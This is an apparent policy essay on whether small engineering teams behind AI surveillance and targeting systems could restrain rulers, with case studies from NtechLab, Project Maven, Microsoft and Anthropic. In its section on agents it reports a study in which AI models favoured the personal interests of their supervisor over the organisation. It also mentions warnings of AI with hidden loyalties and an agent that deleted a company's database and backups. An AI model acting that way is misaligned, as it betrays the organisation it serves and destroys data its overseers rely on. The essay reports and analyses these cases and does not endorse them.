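Engineers who wanted to oppose a ruler could stop work, work slowly, tell outsiders what they know, or quietly change what the system reports. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* describes how officials have long used the first three.

Stopping work is the most visible of these, so the ruler notices immediately and can punish the people responsible. It also works only if nearly everyone takes part. If each update takes 30 hours of human work, one engineer who keeps working can maintain about two of the twenty models in the earlier estimate. If agents reduce that to three hours, one engineer can maintain all twenty. The ruler would have to suspend the two-person rule, which many rulers would do in a crisis.

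Working slowly is easier to hide. In the earlier example, an army repainted its trucks every 30 days, and a team with a six-day cycle missed them a fifth of the time. If the team took 12 days and blamed difficult pictures, it would miss them two-fifths of the time. A ruler might not know that six days was possible, but could use the US Navy's published figure of about a week as a rough standard. If the pipeline recorded every step, the ruler could also see where the extra days went.

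A single engineer could tell outsiders whom the system looks for and how often it is wrong, even if the model never needed retraining. The effect would depend on whether anyone outside could use the information, which is doubtful in a country without a free press or independent courts. The source would also be easier to find in a small team, since a leak from a team of 12 leaves only 12 suspects.

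Quietly changing the system's reports could take as few people as approving a release. The system could then overlook some people or wrongly identify others. This could work at once, whereas a strike would take effect only as the model went out of date.

After a banking scandal in China's Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red in a covid app to stop them from travelling to a protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The depositors noticed immediately, and the affair became public. If someone made a system overlook a person instead, that person would have no reason to complain. The Henan officials used their control against protesters, so the power to change a system's reports does not necessarily restrain the state.

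### What a strike would cost the ruler

Suppose that the whole team stops work on the same day. Without retraining, a model loses half its accuracy every H weeks, and the ruler needs T weeks to replace the team and install a repaired model. By then, the old model has kept this share of its accuracy:

share left = 2^(−T/H)

If accuracy is, for example, the share of enemy trucks that the model finds, an H of four weeks means that each week about 16% of the trucks it still recognises are newly disguised well enough to escape detection. With an H of 156 weeks, or three years, a model loses less than half a percent of its accuracy each week. Both values are assumptions, the first for a targeting model in a war and the second for face matching among people who are not hiding.

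If T is eight weeks, the targeting model falls to 25% of its former accuracy, while the face matcher keeps about 97%. The Ukrainian defence ministry's detection software would find about 18% of enemy targets instead of 70%. The table also includes a middle case for people who can change their appearance and share what works, with an assumed H of 13 weeks.

| Weeks to replace the team (T) | Vehicles in a war (H = 4) | People who are actively evading (H = 13) | People who are not evading, or cannot (H = 156) |
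|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 50% | 81% | 98% |
| 8 | 25% | 65% | 97% |
| 26 | 1% | 25% | 89% |

A ruler who could tolerate a fall to 80% would have nine days to replace the team in the first case, about a month in the second and almost a year in the third. A strike is therefore a serious threat to a ruler if the people being watched or targeted keep adapting, but hardly a threat if they can't. In Xinjiang, for example, police can order people at checkpoints to uncover their faces, and already have photographs from mandatory health checks. Even if all the engineers behind such a system resigned, it would probably still recognise most people years later.

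A leak that helped people evade the cameras could make a strike more effective. If the half-life of the face matcher's accuracy (H) fell from 156 weeks to 13, an eight-week strike would leave the matcher with 65% of its accuracy instead of 97%. This would help protesters in a city more than people who have to pass through checkpoints.

Real drift is less regular than in the formula. When masks spread in 2020, existing face matchers became much worse within weeks, so a strike that spring would have done far more damage than an H of three years implies. In a war, however, the enemy might have no new disguise ready when the strike began, and the targeting model could keep working for a month. Systems that predict behaviour probably go out of date faster than those that match faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people under surveillance keep changing their slang, routes and platforms, so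 a model trained on last month's behaviour is a poor guide to what they do now.

Even a successful strike would leave the ruler with soldiers, and a ruler willing to have them fire on protesters can survive without accurate cameras. Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and by one account the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

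### How quickly a ruler could replace the team

The eight weeks in the example could be four weeks to find and vet new engineers, three for them to learn the pipeline, and one for their first retraining cycle. A ruler who prepared for a strike could shorten each part, which would weaken the team even if its size stayed the same.

Stored documentation helps newcomers learn the system faster. If AI agents can read the old code and explain it to them, the three weeks of learning might become one. T would then be six weeks, and the targeting model would keep 35% of its accuracy instead of 25%. Engineers who know that good documentation makes them replaceable have little reason to write it, but agents can write much of it.

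A ruler could also store several spare models that rely on different features of a truck, and switch to one when the main model starts to fail. The spare would not recognise disguises that the enemy invented later. But if it kept the old accuracy for three weeks, it would decay for only three of the six weeks, and the share left would be 59%.

Vetting takes longest in this example, and a ruler can do it in advance. With a reserve of vetted engineers, T falls to two weeks even without a spare model, and the targeting model keeps 71%. If the ruler has both the reserve and a spare model, the spare could cover the entire gap. A team of four with no reserve should therefore have more bargaining power than a team of four whose replacements are already vetted.

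T also lengthens if the strikers alone hold the signing key, because the replacements can train a good model but can't install it until technicians have reset every drone. A ruler can prevent this by keeping a copy of the key. A ruler can also threaten the strikers' families, which may end the strike long before anyone has found replacements.

Many autocracies would instead depend on foreign companies, because they can't build advanced AI and have to rent it. According to Gunitsky, for example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that the UAE's plans depend on. Rulers have long hired foreign guards, such as the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard, to protect themselves against coups. A foreign company likewise has less reason than a local engineer to support a ruler's rival, but its own government can order it to stop work.

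In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company had to shut them off for everyone, and access returned after about 18 days. If a team could not retrain without those models, a targeting model whose accuracy halves every four weeks would have dropped to 64% of its original accuracy in that time. Most teams could have switched to another company's model before then, unless the same government controlled that model too.

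### If agents do all the maintenance

Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI systems won't run themselves for the foreseeable future, though Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they soon would. If the human work fell from three hours per update to none, engineers could no longer obstruct the ruler by stopping or slowing their work. Davidson and colleagues see a similar risk far beyond engineering, because leaders could replace the people they need with AI systems loyal only to them.

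But somebody would still have to instruct the agents, and the agents may serve that person better than they serve the ruler. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading AI models in simulated organisations. The models' recommendations favoured the personal interests of the person they reported to, at the organisation's expense, although nobody had told them to. The effect was stronger when they reported to a chief executive than when they reported to the board or an outside auditor. If models behave the same way in a ministry, agents that report to the chief engineer will tend to favour the chief engineer. This extrapolates from companies to governments, but it suggests that a ruler should care as much about who supervises the agents as about who wrote them.

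The developers of the agents might have even more power. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI system could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A ruler who dismissed the maintainers to avoid depending on them would depend instead on the developers, who may work for a private company or live in another country.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because these states rely on virtues like loyalty and sacrifice, which a machine can only simulate, and because AI agents might act against the regime on their own. The point about simulation is weak, since a ruler needs agents that reliably obey, whether or not their devotion is sincere. Reliability is a more serious problem. Schneier mentions an agent that had trouble with a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups.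 A ruler would want someone who could notice and stop such a mistake, and that person would belong to the trusted team.

The ruler might also end up controlling the agents. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see such a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The percentages are mostly guesses, but the reason is good and applies at least as well to a dozen engineers as to a large company. If the ruler personally controlled obedient agents, the system would depend on trusting the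 ruler, whom the engineers might otherwise have restrained.

### Who sets the alarm threshold

Somebody has to decide how confident a system must be before it raises an alarm, no matter how much of the maintenance is done by agents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice between pursuing innocent people and missing real opponents "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

One of their examples is a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a threat. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats and 9,999 innocent people. If the police could investigate 500 alarms a day, they would need about 20 days to check them all. Suppose a stricter threshold flagged 70 of the threats and 1,000 innocent people. The police would finish in just over two days but would miss 30 threats. Which threshold is better depends on whether the ruler is more afraid of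 29 extra opponents at large or of 9,000 extra angry citizens, so no calculation can settle the choice.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove this dilemma. But better AI can make it much less severe. At 99.99% accuracy, the same city would have about 100 false alarms for 100 real threats. Their argument is more convincing for systems that search the population for unknown opponents than for systems that look for people on a list. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI can find listed people well in controlled conditions.

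A ruler could personally choose the similarity score that triggers an alarm, and any superior can look up that threshold. But its effect can change each time the team retrains the model. A threshold of 0.64 might produce twice as many alarms with the new version as with the old one. Somebody has to measure the difference and propose a new threshold, and a ruler who can't check the measurement will probably accept the proposal.

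China has tried to put such settings on record, at least for online platforms. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register key details with the internet regulator and update them when the systems change. Major changes can trigger a security review. A similar register for police cameras would make it harder for engineers to change a threshold unnoticed, but it would give more influence to the officials who review the changes and report the results. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when the leadership demands stability and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. A ruler who took control of the threshold away from the engineers would therefore again depend on the kind of subordinates that automation was supposed to replace.

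## What happened when engineers and suppliers refused

There is no public record of a whole trusted team stopping work and leaving a ruler with a failing system. There have been several smaller refusals since 2018, by company founders, ordinary employees and whole companies. Each is a rough test of how much a government depended on the people who refused. To judge that dependence, an analyst needs to know what those people controlled, how soon others replaced them, and whether the system performed worse in the meantime.

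### Two founders leave NtechLab

The closest case involves Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov, the founders of NtechLab, whose face matcher Moscow first tried in 2016. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, they began to discuss winding down all projects in Russia, according to The Insider's *Founders of facial recognition software developer NtechLab resign*. They wanted the company to leave the country with all its employees. Most shareholders sided with the management, Kukharenko said, so the two resigned. One left Russia in December 2021 and the other in March 2022, just after the invasion of Ukraine.

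Kukharenko had been head of research, so he could probably have altered the face matcher himself. Accounts differ on how hard the founders opposed staying in Russia. NtechLab told Reuters that the board had decided unanimously to stay and that neither founder had used a veto, while the founders said the matter never came to a vote. If they did have a veto, it would have been more powerful than resigning, but using it might have been risky because Rostec, a state-owned defence conglomerate, had owned part of the company since 2018.

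The police went on using face recognition without them. On 12 June 2022, a public holiday, face recognition led to the arrest of at least 43 people in the Moscow metro, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system*. Officers told some of those arrested that they had been marked for arrest that day. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* reports that the human rights group OVD-Info counted 141 preventive detentions with face recognition in 2022. Most of the protester arrests described in Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* date from 2021, before the second founder left. But the police had changed whom they were looking for, so a fall in arrests would not show that the software had got worse.

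Moscow also had other suppliers. The BBC's Russian service found city contracts that named four algorithms, from NtechLab, Tevian, VisionLabs and Synesis. All four process the same video at the same time, and a formula combines their results. Supporting and maintaining the system cost about 800 million roubles ($13.4 million) over two years, which is not much for a city of that size to spend to protect itself against losing a supplier.

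Using several algorithms can limit the damage when one supplier leaves. Suppose each of four algorithms independently recognises 80% of the wanted people who pass a camera, and a match by any one of them raises the alarm. Together, they miss 0.2 to the fourth power, or about 2 people in 1,000. If one supplier leaves, the other three miss 8 in 1,000. Real algorithms would miss more, because a mask or a bad camera angle tends to defeat all of them at once, but that overlap also means the fourth algorithm adds little. Moscow's formula may also require more than one match. NtechLab told Reuters that it stopped supplying the metro in 2022, and the city still had three other developers.

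Two people left NtechLab and most of the staff stayed, so the case doesn't show that Moscow could do without engineers. Even if everyone had left in March 2022, the face matcher would still have had more than 80% of its accuracy at the end of the year, given the earlier assumption that it loses half every three years. A real test would have required the engineers at all four companies to leave and the system to run without them for a long time.

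### Google's employees and Project Maven

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System. They made up fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company. Google was helping to develop software that recognised objects in drone video. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019.

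The protest at Google succeeded. Most of the employees who signed had nothing to do with Maven, so their power came mainly from Google's need to keep its researchers and its reputation. But the protest did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to find targets. The department had nine months to find other suppliers, and Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in shortly afterwards. According to CSIS, Palantir has been Maven's main industry partner ever since.

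Maven grew much larger after Google left the project. The ceiling of Palantir's contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing strikes. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

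Google eventually returned to military work as well. In February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which it had made after the protest, and it has since agreed to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Google's departure may still have set the Pentagon back at the time. Eight years is long enough to make up for almost any delay, and there are no public accuracy figures from 2018 and 2019 that would reveal one. Maven might also have been better with Google's help, but nobody can measure that now. The protest also kept Google's AI out of weapons work for nearly seven years.

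### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. On 25 September, after an internal review, the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

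By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers. The Guardian reported that it had transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes of data within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official said that Microsoft's decision had not damaged the military's capabilities. The official had good reason to understate any damage, but the claim is plausible, because Microsoft controlled storage and general-purpose software that other large cloud companies also sell.

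Unit 8200 had 50 days between the first article and the day Microsoft cut off its access. If Microsoft had blocked access on the day the article appeared, the unit might have lost the recordings, or at least been unable to use them for a while. But Microsoft would have had to act on a newspaper report before its own review had established anything, and without giving its customer a fair amount of time to leave.

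### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model Claude powered the language functions of the Maven Smart System. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

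The government reacted within a day. About an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a step that Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

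Replacing them was slow at first. The Pentagon was using Claude in its operations in Iran, and its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a statement quoted by CSIS that this was because integrating a model into classified systems takes a lot of work and the department had relied on a single vendor.

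The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The whole replacement therefore took about seven months.

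Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude in Maven had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Neither man is neutral, because Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models and Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic. Sankar also said that one person could now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. That compares planning with AI to planning without it, so it can't show whether Maven got better or worse when it stopped using Claude.

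One official did describe a loss of productivity, telling Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where users couldn't build agents. The difference may have little to do with which company's model runs there.

The case is a weak test of a strike because Anthropic never stopped the service. It refused a contract term, and the Pentagon went on using Claude while preparing replacements. Maven also relies on separate computer-vision models to find objects such as trucks. Claude answered questions in ordinary language and helped analysts interpret what those models had detected. An official of the geospatial agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, so losing them overnight would have slowed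 the army a great deal, but the vision models would still have found targets.

The courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that one of two parallel designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, although Anthropic had not shut anything down.

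Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to one. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will presumably take that into account when the Pentagon sends them a contract.

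Anthropic's refusal may still have had some effect. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Scientific American. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under pressure from inside and outside the company. It is unclear how tightly those limits bind a department that insists on use for "all lawful purposes". If the limits do bind it, Anthropic got part of what it had asked for despite losing the contract.

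### A cut-off that nobody at the company chose

In June 2026, Anthropic did switch off a service, this time on the government's orders. This was the 18-day export-control cut-off mentioned earlier. According to Gunitsky, the US Commerce Department's order applied until 30 June. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out American users too, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

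In February the same company had refused a demand from the defense department and accepted the consequences. A company can legally turn down a contract term, but it breaks the law if it ignores an export-control order. A foreign ruler who rents AI from an American company therefore depends less on the conscience of the company's engineers than on US government policy, which can change overnight. There are no public reports that any state's surveillance or targeting failed during those 18 days. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available, so the order is evidence of how inconvenient a cut-off is, but not of how dangerous one could be.

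Open-weight models weaken this hold. Their developers publish them for download, and anyone who has downloaded one can run it on their own computers, where no company or government can switch it off. The Pentagon now uses such models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan. If a ruler's retraining agents had run on a downloaded model, they would not have been interrupted in June.

But the ruler would then need people to run the model. The supplier handles the upkeep of rented agents, while a team that hosts its own has to keep the servers working and decide when to install a newer version. Hosting therefore gives back to local engineers some of the power that a foreign company would have had.

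The ruler also needs chips, and withholding them has not worked quickly either. NtechLab and VisionLabs both used Nvidia chips to match faces quickly. Nvidia stopped selling to Russian companies when the United States imposed export controls in March 2022, but Biometric Update reports that Reuters found customs records showing that imports continued through that October. Chips already in a data centre also keep working for years.

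### The air traffic controllers of 1981

All these refusals involved people or companies that the state could replace with a competitor. Examples of most of a skilled workforce stopping on the same morning come from outside computing. On 3 August 1981, nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers, about three-quarters of the total, went on strike over pay and working hours. Federal employees had no right to strike, and President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who had not.

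The controllers had good reason to think they couldn't be replaced, since their work was difficult, a mistake could kill hundreds of people, and training a new controller took years. But the government had prepared for a strike. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 people from the military ran the system with roughly a third of the usual staff. They did it by handling fewer aircraft. Airlines flew about half their normal schedule at first, and officials soon put the figure at about three-quarters. The aviation authority hoped to restore full staffing in two years, but it took closer to ten.

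Replacing the strikers was slow and expensive, as they had predicted, but this did not force the government to give in as they had hoped, because it could tolerate a worse service for years. A ruler could ration surveillance in the same way, by keeping the models for the capital up to date and letting those for the provinces become outdated.

The air traffic controllers' case differs in two important ways. The aviation authority had thousands of supervisors who had once been controllers, whereas a trusted team of a dozen may have no one above it who can do the work. Aircraft also don't try to evade air traffic control, so the controllers' replacements could use the same radar and procedures for as long as they liked. But a targeting model that no one maintains gets worse every week if the opposing army keeps repainting its trucks.

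### Why the refusals failed

| Case | Who refused | What they controlled | Replacement | Known effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NtechLab, 2021–2022 | Two founders | Leadership and research at one of Moscow's four face-matching suppliers | The remaining staff, apparently at once | None visible; detentions continued |
| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 employees, then the company | Some of Maven's object recognition | Palantir became the main partner; nine months' notice | Unknown in 2018–2019; Maven later grew |
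| Microsoft, 2025 | The company, after press reports and staff protests | Cloud storage and AI services | The unit moved its data within days | None, according to an Israeli official |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company | Maven's language model | Models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia, within about seven months | None, according to the Pentagon and Palantir |
| Export controls, June 2026 | The US government | Two Anthropic models | Access returned after about 18 days | No reported failure of surveillance or targeting |
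| Air traffic controllers, 1981 | Nearly 13,000 strikers | About three-quarters of the workforce | Supervisors, non-strikers and the military, at once; about ten years to restore staffing | About half of normal flights at first |

Open refusals have not taken a capability away from a determined government for long, mainly, it seems, because the government has time to look for someone else to do the work. People who refuse on principle usually do it in public and by the rules, by writing letters, arguing with the board or negotiating over a contract. A model only starts to go out of date when work on it stops, and in the cases of Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, the customer could prepare before that happened.

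A failed refusal can also weaken the next one. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the "number one idea" was now to have several. The Pentagon now has the arrangement Moscow already had for its cameras, in which the buyer doesn't depend heavily on any one supplier.

Still, none of the six cases involved a small team with sole control of a targeting model during a war. The Anthropic case suggests that such a team could have a lot of power. The Pentagon, with more money and more suppliers than any autocrat, needed about six months to move 90% of its classified work to other models. If it had suddenly lost the people who retrain its computer-vision models and needed another six months to replace them, a model whose accuracy halves every four weeks would have fallen to about 1% of its original accuracy.

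The table also leaves out quiet refusals, which are the most likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers because nobody knows the real ones, that ten engineers refuse openly and all fail, while ten others quietly let their models get worse and five of them are never caught. A quarter of the refusals would have succeeded, but an analyst working from news reports would count no successes. Even the NtechLab founders' refusal, which was not strictly secret, was slow to surface. They began arguing for an exit in 2020, and Reuters did not report it until March 2023. By then, Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation had put them back on its list of "warmongers", partly because their repentance had not been public enough.

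Sabotage is even harder to find in the record. An engineer who deliberately lets a camera network miss protesters produces the same error rates as one who was slow to notice a new kind of mask. If the ruler discovers the sabotage, the secret police have little reason to announce it, and an engineer who is never caught has good reason to keep quiet for as long as the regime lasts.

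## When a small team restrains a ruler and when it serves one

Engineers who can disable a ruler's cameras have power over the ruler. They could use it to refuse to help arrest protesters, or to ask for bigger houses for themselves. An analyst who finds that a team could restrain a ruler still has to ask whether its members would want to, and for whose benefit.

The Praetorian Guard had plenty of power and used it mostly for itself. In March 193, guardsmen murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline among them, and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. The guards did not ask for fairer courts or lower taxes in the provinces, and they never tried to protect anyone's rights. Julianus lasted nine weeks, and the guards could not protect him from Septimius Severus, a general who marched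 on Rome from the Danube. Severus then dismissed the whole guard and filled it with his own soldiers.

### A dozen people are cheap to reward

Suppose a ruler pays each member of a team of 12 a $5 million bonus every year. In a country of 50 million people, that would cost $60 million, or $1.20 per person. The same bonus for 2,000 people would cost $10 billion, or $200 per person. A ruler who needs the support of two million people can't make them all rich, and has to offer things like safe streets and working hospitals, which also benefit people whose support the ruler doesn't need.

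Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow built a general theory on this reasoning in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In *selectorate theory*, the selectorate is everyone whose support could help make somebody leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it that a leader needs to stay in power. Leaders who need a large coalition do best by spending on public goods, while those who need only a small one do best by paying their supporters privately.

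*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies and states have stayed in line with people's interests only because they needed people to take part, and that this need will end once machines are more competitive. A ruler who replaces 2,000 analysts and informers with software and 12 engineers no longer has to keep 2,000 families content.

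### Would scarce engineers stay loyal?

Selectorate theory also predicts that supporters will be more loyal to their leader when they are few and easily replaced. Someone who helps a challenger take power can't count on keeping a place afterwards, because the new leader can choose from the whole selectorate. If the coalition has W places, the selectorate has S members and the new leader picks at random, the chance of keeping a place is W/S, which is low when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large.

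A trusted team is certainly small, but its members may be hard to replace. Suppose a place on a team of 12 is worth $1 million more over a career than the next best job. If 1,200 people could do the work, an engineer who backs a challenger has a 1% chance of keeping the place, so the challenger has to offer $990,000 in advance to make up for the expected loss. If only 16 people could do it, the chance is 75% and $250,000 is enough. (This assumes that the plot is sure to succeed. The risk of punishment would raise both prices.)

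By this reasoning, a ruler should expect less loyalty from scarce engineers than from courtiers whom almost anyone could replace. AI agents reduce this difference in loyalty by letting more people do the engineers' work. A reserve of vetted replacements has the same effect, and a ruler might want one anyway in case of a strike.

Scarce engineers can demand more, but they are still likely to demand it for themselves. When the Kremlin granted favours to programmers in 2022, other young men were still liable to be called up, and the police went on detaining protesters. The theory would predict this for a small group with scarce skills. However, it assumes that supporters mainly want rewards, so it can't predict how many engineers would refuse on principle, as the founders of NtechLab did when they resigned.

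A small team also shares the blame for what it has done. The pipeline's records show who approved each release, so a prosecutor could quickly identify them after a change of government. Proving what each of 2,000 informers had done would be much harder. An engineer who has helped track down hundreds of dissidents therefore has reason to fear the ruler's fall, even after coming to hate the ruler. A challenger could offer an amnesty, and one for 12 people would anger fewer victims' families than one for an entire secret police force. But the engineers would have to believe the offer, and they would have no way to enforce it.

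### Small teams leak less

A larger workforce can also restrain a ruler because somebody in it will eventually talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of this. Each person who knows a secret has a small chance p of revealing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know it, the yearly rate of failure is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

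L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* lists them as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, a scandal over the FBI's forensic evidence, and PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. The experiment stayed hidden for about 25 years and the other two for about six. Grimes set p at 4 in a million per person per year, which errs in the conspirators' favour.

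The table shows the chance of a leak within ten years at that rate and at the highest rate of the three cases, which is about 250 in a million.

| People who know | At 4 in a million a year | At 250 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05% | 3% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 8% | 98% |

Readers soon found problems with the paper. One reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had used an equation for a constant rate of failure in cases where the rate changes because conspirators die off. Some of the resulting curves went down as well as up, which is wrong because a revealed secret can't become secret again. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*. The mistake doesn't affect the table, which assumes a group of constant size.

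A second complaint in the same discussion, more relevant here, is that the three cases gave rates too far apart to establish a general rate. Two were about 5 in a million, and the third was 50 times higher. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used a low one. That is fair, but the absolute percentages are still almost useless. All three secrets also came out eventually. The sample can't include secrets that nobody revealed, so even the lowest rate could be too high.

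The comparison between team sizes is more reliable. At Grimes's rate, a workforce of 2,000 is about 160 times as likely to leak as a team of 12, and at most plausible rates the small team would still be far less likely to leak. But the model assumes that people act independently and that events don't change how likely they are to talk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes reused the model, calls the process "memoryless". An engineer who has just learned that a targeting model helped to kill a busload of children is probably more likely to talk than usual.

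The leak rate also depends on what a leaker has to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. For 12 people to have an even chance of a leak within ten years, each would need about a 0.6% chance of leaking per year, roughly 1,500 times Grimes's figure. That rate isn't absurd for people who find their work appalling and have somewhere safe to go, but it is far too high an estimate for people paid $5 million a year whose families can't leave the country.

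### Guards from abroad

A ruler who worries about engineers' consciences could hire foreigners. In 988 the Byzantine emperor Basil II, who distrusted his own troops, took on several thousand warriors from Rus, who became the Varangian Guard. Gulf monarchies still hire foreign guards, as Gunitsky notes. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts at home. Bahrain has recruited foreigners for its police.

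Foreign guards suit a ruler, and the public has reason to fear them, because they have no relatives in the crowd and no local faction to put on the throne. The engineer in the earlier example turns against the ruler after the police shoot a cousin. A foreign engineer with no family in the country couldn't have that motive.

But foreign engineers depend less on the ruler than foreign soldiers did. A Varangian who deserted lost his pay and was a long way from home. An engineer who works for an American cloud company can refuse from an office in Seattle, out of reach of the ruler's police. The company may still want the contract, and its government may want the ruler as an ally. Citizens of a Gulf monarchy would therefore depend on the policy of a foreign government they have no vote in.

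### When one refusal is enough

The argument so far suggests that a small team helps the ruler. The best reason to expect more restraint from a small team is that one refusal can stop the work. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing an order to make the cameras track striking nurses. In a force of 2,000, about 100 people would refuse and the other 1,900 would carry out the order. In a team of 12, there is a 46% chance that at least one person would refuse.

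The effect of that refusal depends on who has to approve a release. If all 12 members must sign, one refusal stops it. If three key holders must all sign, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them refuses. If any two members are enough, the release is stopped only if at least 11 of the 12 refuse, which is practically impossible at these odds. Rulers usually write these rules, and a two-person rule of this kind protects them from a lone saboteur but does almost nothing to protect the public from them.

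Members of a small team also find it harder to tell themselves that someone else will do the job anyway. An engineer who holds one of three signing keys knows exactly what a signature will do, while a soldier in a line of 500 can shoot wide without anyone knowing whether it made a difference.

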